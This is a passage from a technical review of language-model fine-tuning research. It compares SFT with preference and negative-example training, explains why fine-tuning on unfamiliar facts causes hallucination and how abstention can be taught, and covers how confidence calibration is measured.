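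They trained Mistral 7B on the 61,000 chosen answers in UltraFeedback and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | Source of bad answers | Average | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 61.79 | 45.26 | 49.72 |
| ORPO | the base model | 61.97 | 45.41 | 53.41 |
| SPIN | the base model | 57.80 | 46.02 | 23.11 |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | the base model | 51.40 | 2.58 | 18.85 |
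| DFT | the base model | 62.84 | 48.22 | 51.20 |
| SFT, then DPO | labelled pairs | 62.98 | 47.54 | 47.69 |

The best method of training on bad answers scored about one point above SFT, and the worst scored ten points below it. After SimPO, the model almost entirely lost its ability to solve school mathematics problems. The choice of good answers mattered more than the contrast with bad ones. SFT on a different set of demonstrations, UltraChat, followed by DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs, averaged only 57.67, four points below plain SFT on the chosen UltraFeedback answers.

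These averages may understate the benefit of contrast for open-ended writing, since five of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DFT beat SFT, and DPO with labelled pairs beat DFT.

### Which bad answers are useful?

A bad answer that the model would never give teaches it little. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) varied the wrong answers used in multiple-choice training. Their system scores each option by comparing its likelihood under two models, one trained on right answers and the other on wrong answers. Plausible near-misses had more influence than other wrong answers. Training on right answers alone did not significantly reduce the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, which fits the pattern in the previous section. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) extends this idea by training a separate model to write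 wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then using them as training data.

In longer answers, where the mistake occurs also matters. A solution can reach the wrong result after many sound steps, and those steps can be worth learning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compares two SFT datasets of 19,000 solutions to the same prompts, one with only correct final answers and the other with only incorrect ones. The model trained on the incorrect solutions still beat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 31.67% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Across benchmarks, it was 5–10% behind the model trained on correct solutions. Many of the incorrect solutions contained useful habits, such as checking earlier work and trying another approach. A training method that lowers the probability of every token in a wrong solution also makes those habits less likely.

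Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) show in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* how much training on bad answers can matter. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, then used SFT to train 7-billion-parameter models on them. As the number of examples D grew, the error rate fell slowly, roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, a harder set. Doubling the data therefore removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

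They then tried three ways of using the fine-tuned model's own solutions to the same problems. Rejection sampling, which kept up to four correct solutions per problem, worked as well as doubling the original data. Standard DPO, which paired a correct solution with an incorrect one, stopped improving as the number of problems grew. For the third method, they sampled continuations to find the first step in each incorrect solution from which the model usually could not recover, cut the solution off there, and used the shortened version as the rejected answer. This method worked as well as increasing the original data eightfold.

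The gain in accuracy is smaller than the eightfold figure makes it sound. According to the fitted curves, using eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Standard DPO also had access to incorrect solutions, so the improvement over DPO came from showing the model where they went wrong. Setlur and colleagues also found that correct solutions can contain irrelevant or mistaken steps, which SFT teaches along with the rest. Contrasting individual steps helped the model unlearn them.

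### How filtering brings contrast into SFT

Rejection sampling ends with ordinary SFT on good answers, but selecting those answers is a form of contrast. If the model trained on all of its own samples, the updates would cancel on average, as in the proof about linear SPIN. Any systematic change must therefore come from choosing which samples to keep.

We can make this exact for a single update on fresh samples. Let r(y) be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let p be the share that pass. Then the average update from the passing answers is

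Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ π(y) · (r(y) − p) · ∇ log π(y)

The two sides are equal because the extra term is p times the sum that cancels. On the right-hand side, passing answers have a weight of 1 − p and failing answers have a weight of −p. If 40% of answers pass, SFT on those answers has the same average effect as raising their probability with a weight of 0.6 and lowering the probability of failing answers with a weight of 0.4, which is a basic form of RL. The failing answers never appear in the training data, but the judge's decision to leave them out conveys the same preference for passing answers over failing ones.

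The equality weakens when developers build one fixed file of good answers and train on it many times. Tajwar and colleagues prove a related result for methods that weight or filter answers by score before SFT. These methods minimise a version of the reverse KL divergence, as RL does, if developers keep drawing new samples from the current model. If developers use a fixed file, they minimise the forward KL divergence instead and spread probability over everything in the file. SFT on curated data therefore behaves more like RL the more often the data is refreshed.

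Supervised training can also use the wrong answers directly. *NFT* (2025), short for "negative-aware fine-tuning", uses the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones. If we know the overall mixture and the share of right answers, a model of the right answers implies a model of the wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it gives a certain answer 30% of the time. If that answer makes up 10% of the right answers, it must make up 50% of the wrong ones. NFT fits the implied model to the wrong answers by maximum likelihood, as SFT does with right answers. Making a wrong answer more likely in the implied model makes it less likely in the model of right answers, which is the one the developers keep.

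Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of right and wrong answers in RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with the model making eight attempts at each. One version learned only from right attempts, a method similar to repeated rejection sampling, and another learned only from wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

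Training on right attempts improved pass@1, but the model fell behind the untrained one when both had more than eight attempts. Training on wrong attempts gave a pass@1 similar to full RL's and a pass@256 that matched or beat the untrained model's. The difference was larger with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage. Training on wrong attempts raised its pass@1 without thinking to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking, while training on right attempts brought no improvement.

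The result is odd because the two objectives, as Zhu and colleagues define them, have the same gradient. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so raising one total is the same as lowering the other. With unlimited fresh samples and exact updates, the two objectives would produce identical models. The difference must come from the limited number of samples and the details of the updates.

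One likely cause is lost variety. Suppose a problem has 20 correct solutions and the model's eight attempts include two of them. Training on those two takes probability away from the other 18 as well as from the mistakes, so the same two are more likely to come up in the next round. Training against the six mistakes instead frees probability for all 20 correct solutions. The measurements fit this explanation, since the variety of the model's outputs fell quickly when it trained only on right attempts but stayed close to the untrained model's when it trained only on wrong ones. Learning from mistakes alone still works only if the model already gives right answers some probability, and both Qwen models were strong at mathematics before this training.

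### Why train a reward model first?

Training a reward model on preference pairs and then running RL on its scores adds no human judgements beyond those in the pairs. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any, which is a standard result in information theory. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask why this two-stage method usually works better than fitting the language model to the pairs directly, as DPO does.

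They first prove that, under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then running RL gives the same language model as fitting one directly to the pairs. Any language model implies a reward for an answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that language models imply. The reward that best fits the pairs is then log π for some language model π. RL with a bonus for varied answers makes each answer's probability proportional to e^reward, and e^(log π) is π. Fitting a language model directly to the same pairs also gives π. A similar proof covers DPO with its reference model.

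The experiments contradicted this. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text in two ways, using the same human-labelled pairs, starting model and DPO loss for both. The first method ran DPO directly on the pairs. The second trained a reward model on the pairs, used it to score 25 new summaries for each prompt, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The second method's summaries had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. The second method even improved a model already trained with DPO on the same human pairs.

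They found evidence against several simple explanations for the gap. It remained when both routes took the same number of training steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for new summaries barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from having more samples. The second route also still helped when all of the original pairs came from a single model, which counts against the idea that reward models do better because they use varied data better.

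Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules, a reward model can learn to judge summaries from less data than a model would need to learn to write them. RL then only has to search among models that score well under that simple rule. The argument resembles Joshi and colleagues' theorem about correct demonstrations, in which the rule for correctness can be simple even when the demonstrator's behaviour is complex.

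Two observations support the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well when it was much smaller than the model that wrote them as when it was the same size. Separate reward models also classified held-out pairs of summaries more accurately than language models trained directly on the same training data.

Swamy and colleagues then tested two tasks on which the gap should shrink. For two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge, the reward model added only about one point of win rate. In the other task, the score was the overlap between a summary and a hidden reference summary, and the reward model added nothing. Judging is no easier than writing in that task, because a perfect judge would have to know the reference and could then copy it.

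Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, and a reward model that has never seen the reference may give poor feedback. The experiments also cover only summarisation with fairly small models. Still, Swamy and colleagues found the least evidence against this hypothesis, and they expect the gap to disappear with enough preference data.

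### Where the lost probability goes

Training against a bad answer lowers its probability, but developers don't choose which other answers become more likely. The update reverses the SFT gradient. It lowers the bad token's logit by the step size times 1 − π_k, where π_k is that token's probability, and raises every other token's logit by the step size times that other token's probability. The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest boost, whether or not it is good. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

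Suppose a model gives a dull answer a probability of 0.80, a good one 0.15 and a bad one 0.05. After one training step of size 1 against the bad answer, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The bad answer has almost disappeared, but the good one has also lost over a third of its probability.

The effect can help when the model is likely to make the mistake. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.60, the right one 0.30 and another 0.10, the same kind of step changes them to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Zhu and colleagues sampled the mistakes from the model itself, which may explain why they had good results with wrong answers alone. Their loss also multiplies each push by the token's current probability, so it pushes unlikely tokens very little. Standard DPO often uses rejected answers from other models or people, to which the model being trained may assign very low probability.

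Ren and Sutherland measured the effect during DPO on such answers. The probability of every answer they had prepared fell, including the chosen one. Meanwhile, the average log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position, summed over the answer, rose from −113 to −63. This can make a model repeat its most probable phrases.

They also found that running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO partly fixed the problem. The rejected answers were then no longer unlikely, so lowering their probability did less damage. Before DPO, this model's answers won 47% of comparisons with the usual SFT model's, as judged by ChatGPT. After both models had four passes of DPO, its answers won 69% as judged by ChatGPT and 60% as judged by Claude.

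DPO can lower or raise the probability of the chosen answer. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, that probability fell in the 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm but rose in the 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. They suggest it rose because the larger model had more capacity and the answers in each UltraFeedback pair were easier to tell apart. DPO's loss permits either outcome because it depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's.

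Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead set separate limits on the probabilities of correct and incorrect behaviour. In a task where a model must decide whether to call a software tool, their training requires the correct behaviour to stay above a minimum probability and each of three incorrect behaviours to stay below a maximum. The limits apply to every example, but training loosens them where enforcing them would do too much harm elsewhere. Across the tasks they tested, this reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance.

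DPO's focus on differences also helps to explain how a preference-trained model can still rank pairs wrongly, as Chen and colleagues found in 2024. The loss depends on the change from the reference model, so it can fall while the rejected answer is still more likely than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely. Doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss, but the rejected answer is still 25 times as likely.

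DPO can still improve the answers users see without correcting how the model ranks the two answers in each training pair. Ranking accuracy is measured on those fixed texts, and the model might never write either of them.

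## Does imitation teach a model to state facts it does not know?

A correct answer can still be a bad demonstration if the model cannot know that it is correct. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that SFT on such answers teaches models to hallucinate, meaning to make fluent factual claims that are false or that they have no basis for.

### Schulman's argument

Schulman describes a pretrained model as holding a web of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports two examples from the talk. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as science fiction and the model already has that fact, it learns to output facts it has. If a demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model did not pick up that fact in pretraining, it learns to produce a film title without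 having the fact. The opposite mistake is to train the model to say "I don't know" when it does have the fact, which teaches it to withhold facts it has.

The demonstrator can't reliably avoid either mistake, because the right label depends on what the model knows, which the demonstrator can't see. Suppose we need labels for 100 factual questions, and the model knows the answers to 60. One demonstrator looks up every answer. Another answers from memory and says so when they don't know. They know 70 of the answers, and the model knows 50 of those.

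| Source of the labels | Answers the model knows | Answers it doesn't know | "I don't know" where it knows | "I don't know" where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator who looks everything up | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest demonstrator who knows 70 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Labels matched to the model | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The first demonstrator gives the model 40 examples that teach it to guess. The second is honest throughout, but still gives the model 20 examples that teach it to guess and 10 that teach it to withhold answers.

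The same problem arises when another model writes the demonstrations. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT knows more than they do. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the small models may learn to abstain on questions that they could answer but ChatGPT could not.

Goldberg points out that a model trained on an unfamiliar fact can respond in two ways. It may memorise that one answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg concludes that developers must use RL for questions that draw on the model's own knowledge. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so they get low scores in RL.

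This argument, which Goldberg calls provable, assumes that developers don't know what the model knows. Developers can find out, at least roughly, by asking it questions. The argument also does not establish how much a model memorises and how much it generalises, which only experiments can show.

A reader objected in a comment on Goldberg's post that the SFT models in the InstructGPT study hallucinated less than both the base models and the models after RL. But that study counted made-up details in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from the prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has to rely on memory.

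### Where the guesses come from

Suppose the 40 unfamiliar questions all ask for someone's month of birth, and the demonstrations always give the correct month. If birthdays are spread evenly, a model without the facts minimises its SFT loss by giving each month a probability of 1/12. It gives "I don't know" a probability of zero, because no demonstrator wrote it. When asked such a question, the model picks a month and states it without hedging, just as it would if it had learned the answer.

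In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" from the unfamiliar examples in its training data and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the correct option for every unfamiliar question was B or C, half of the time each. Both models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second's approached half B and half C.

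Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions to test whether SFT can teach a model when to say "I don't know". They compared three sets of labels.

| Labels in the training data | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | more and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions only | more and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

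This result is the most direct support for Schulman's argument, because only the labels differed between the models. It also counts against Goldberg's conclusion that RL is necessary, because SFT taught the model when to abstain as long as the labels matched what the model knew.

### Learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

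They first estimated what the model knew. For every question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For each prompt they collected one answer generated by choosing the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at random. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Base model's answers across the ten prompts | Share of questions |
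|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | the most probable answer is always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | the most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | the most probable answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer is ever right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained for 50 passes over the data, by which time the model had learned every answer. They also recorded results with early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate development set peaks. In these experiments, that happened after 5 to 10 passes.

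Test accuracy was lower when a higher share of the training questions were Unknown, however long the training lasted. But a set with more Unknown questions also has fewer known ones, so the team trained again after removing the Unknown questions without replacing them. Removing them made almost no difference with early stopping, but raised test accuracy a great deal after 50 passes through the data. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones, so at the early stopping point it had learned most of the known answers and few of the Unknown ones.

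A simple regression described the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding fraction for Unknown facts. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half known and half Unknown, it gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known answers and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned both. Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that were absent from the training data, where the coefficients were +3.2 for K and −3.0 for U.

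The damage is clearest in models trained on a single category.

| Training set | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
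| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over Unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% right on test questions that the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts. Early stopping avoids most of this harm. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the highest accuracy, better than training on only the best-known facts.

These figures measure accuracy, not how often a model abstains. The model trained only on HighlyKnown facts got 0.6% of the Unknown test questions right. No demonstration had shown it how to decline, so it presumably guessed at nearly all of them. Removing unfamiliar facts from the training data therefore preserves a model's existing knowledge, but doesn't teach it to decline questions it can't answer.

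### Why do the old facts suffer?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of answering without drawing on its knowledge. If so, the guessing that Schulman described extends to questions that the model could have answered. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation against two others. One is that the model has limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones. The other is interference, where new facts disturb old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

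They first repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

To separate the explanations, they taught models invented facts about subjects with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and about subjects named with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts about realistically named subjects, but even a million facts about subjects with random codes caused almost none.

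This is strong evidence that lack of room is not the cause, since a million facts take up space whatever their subjects are called. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when it sees a code, which would not affect its answers about real cities. The experiment measures the loss of known facts, so it does not test Kang and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar questions.

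The wording of the question matters as well as the name in it. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them in extra pretraining, then used half of those for fine-tuning and half for testing. When they replaced all the fine-tuning examples of one type, such as birth years, with facts about the 1,000 unfamiliar people, accuracy on that type fell by about half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy on real-world questions from Wikidata also fell, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

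A small number of unfamiliar facts could do serious harm if they were the only examples of their type, but the damage was much milder when some known examples of that type stayed in the training data. Part of the damage may therefore come from a lack of practice at recalling that type of fact rather than from the unfamiliar facts themselves.

Dang and colleagues traced the damage to attention, the mechanism that lets the network use earlier tokens to predict the next one. After training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. A model that mostly ignores the name in "What major did … study?" can still produce a plausible subject, but only by guessing. The harm also spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.6% on questions that used similar words but had a different meaning,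 compared with 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

When the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, the model lost less accuracy on the affected type and on the Wikidata questions. But its attention to names in the Wikidata questions fell further with the penalty than without it, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the lost accuracy.

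A wrong answer after SFT doesn't prove that the fact is gone. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the model has lost the fact, it can still recognise the fact but fails to produce it, or it gives the right answer in words that the scoring doesn't accept. Another experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that many of the facts survive. They took a training set of 80% unfamiliar and 20% known facts and put the known facts last. Accuracy on the invented people rose close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and well above that of a model trained on the same examples in random order. Those examples didn't include the test facts, so the model must have kept them from the extra pretraining.

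### How much hallucination comes from elsewhere?

Base models state falsehoods before fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the statistics of pretraining cause this even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the problem then persists because of how developers test models.

The first part of their argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a base model and treat it as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then test the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

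error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at that threshold, and is usually small after pretraining. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.005. Suppose the model has no information about 20% of birthdays. The classifier can only toss a coin on those, so it gets about 10% of the whole test wrong, and the model must write a false birthday about 20% of the time.

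Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing using a result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can avoid this bound by saying "I don't know" more often than the training text does, and fine-tuning could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores discourage developers from teaching this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model that is 10% sure of an answer gets 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question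 and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

The two accounts make different predictions. If Schulman is right, two copies of one base model should behave differently on unfamiliar questions when only their SFT labels differ, as Kang and colleagues found. If Kalai and colleagues are right, base models should make more mistakes about facts that are rare in the pretraining text, and models should keep guessing after RL whenever a wrong answer and an abstention get the same score.

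Kang and colleagues' RL experiments support that last prediction. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, it abstained more as the questions became less familiar. Without that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 60% sure, since 2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4.

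RL stops a model from guessing only if it scores abstaining above a wrong answer, which the right-or-wrong checks common in RL on mathematics don't do. The two accounts are otherwise compatible: a model can be wrong because it lacks some facts, and it answers anyway because of the labels and scores used in training. Neither account predicts that learning new facts should damage a model's knowledge of old ones, which interference explains better.

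### Teaching a model to abstain

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown questions in their half-and-half training set with "I don't know". R-Tuning, a method from 2023, similarly bases its labels on whether the model already gets a question right. From Gekhman and colleagues' accuracy figures and the share of questions the model answered, we can work out how many of 100 test questions it would get right, get wrong or leave unanswered.

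| Label for Unknown training questions | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | early stopping | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | early stopping | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, the model trained on the new labels gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, though, the relabelled model scores lower, at 36 points against 43. It also identifies the questions it can answer correctly only roughly, since it is still wrong on 38% of those it answers.

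Matched labels take a lot of computing. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times per question, more than 15 million times in total, and the labels fit only that model. Long answers are even harder to label because one answer may contain dozens of facts, only some of which the model knows.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the idea to long answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each demonstration into separate claims, writes five questions about each claim, and keeps only the claims that the base model can recall fairly consistently. A second model then rewrites the demonstration without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. With Qwen 3 4B as the base model, about 79% of the factual claims in their 3,468 demonstrations passed. They trained that model on the rewritten demonstrations and asked it for biographies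 of 500 people. The number of unsupported claims in the table is calculated from their other figures.

| Training of Qwen 3 4B | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| SFT on the base model's own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| SFT without claims of low probability (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
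| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's own fully trained version | 243 | 6,100 | about 4,000 | 60.5% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims and about half of the supported ones. Almost all of its refusals were about people for whom the standard model had made things up. Removing claims that the base model considered improbable cut unsupported claims by about a third and kept nearly all of the supported ones. Training on the base model's own answers didn't help, because those answers contain its mistakes. Alibaba's released version refused about as often as Recall Rewrite but made more than twice as many supported claims. It went through far more training of several kinds, so the comparison doesn't show which part of that training helped.

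Other methods protect old facts while the model learns from unfiltered data. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model during later training when its predictions moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned the new facts. When they instead updated only the attention layers, accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. *PRISM* (2026) changes the SFT loss to limit how much training raises the model's confidence in tokens that carry facts. These methods may leave the model with fewer false beliefs, but none of them trains it on examples of saying "I don't know".

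RL doesn't require finding out in advance what the model knows, because it scores whatever the model writes. But RL can't reinforce abstention in a model that never says "I don't know", so Goldberg suggests starting with some SFT on abstentions. Goldberg also warns that a model may learn to abstain too often, and that it is hard to design scores that prevent this.

For long answers, RL usually needs a reward model, which can have the same weakness as SFT. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which contained true facts that the reward model could not check. It learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. They trained another on answers from its own base model. The base model was usually wrong when it wrote about something unfamiliar, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

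| Training of Llama 2 7B | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on the base model's answers | 64% | 80% |

The RL model trained with the more cautious reward model wrote at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. It gave less detail on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about the television show "Sam and Friends", the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the RL model described a series of short films with puppets.

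## Is a fine-tuned model's confidence still a guide to its accuracy?

Wrong answers do less harm if the model's confidence shows which ones to doubt. A system could then pass doubtful answers to a person, or look up the facts before replying. Researchers measure confidence in several ways, and fine-tuning doesn't affect every measure in the same way.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the answer it writes. It is easiest to read on a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. For longer answers, researchers often average the token probabilities.

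Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, regardless of wording. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.2. No single wording has a probability above 0.4, but about 90% of samples will give Paris as the answer.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "very high". A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "true" when asked whether an answer is correct.

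### Measuring the gap

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

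Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, its ECE is 0.20. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 65 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.05, and the ECE for all 200 answers is 0.125.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 30% that are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. One such measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for the model that is always 70% confident.

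### Why SFT can inflate probabilities

The SFT loss keeps falling after the model has learned the training answers. Raising a demonstrated token's probability from 0.60 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.51 to 0.01, even though the token was already the model's first choice.

One way to do this is to scale up all the logits. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 but keeps their order. Researchers call this sharpening.

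Repeated passes over a few examples make sharpening more likely. Suppose a model can't predict which of two answers is right for a certain kind of question, but the more common answer is right 70% of the time. On new questions, giving the more common answer a probability of 0.7 produces the lowest possible average loss, 0.61. After enough passes over the same ten examples, the model can memorise each answer and bring its training loss close to zero. If it then gives the more common answer a probability of 0.99 on new questions, its average loss on them is 1.39. The training loss doesn't reflect this increase because it covers only the memorised examples.

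A good objection to this account is that cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop this objection into a theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to a group of answers of which only 60% are right. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the model's average loss is 0.70, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.67. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. Training on a large corpus should find such easy improvements, so base models should be well calibrated. SFT uses the same loss, so the argument can apply to it too.

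Their experiments support this for base models. In more than 650 evaluations, they sampled 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured how much the answers agreed. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When base models first wrote out their reasoning (a chain of thought), they were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

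SFT can easily break the theory's conditions. Calibration depends on the loss on new examples, so it can fail once that loss starts to rise, even while the training loss falls. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models well past that point because people's ratings of the outputs kept improving. The theory also applies only when the test questions resemble the training data.

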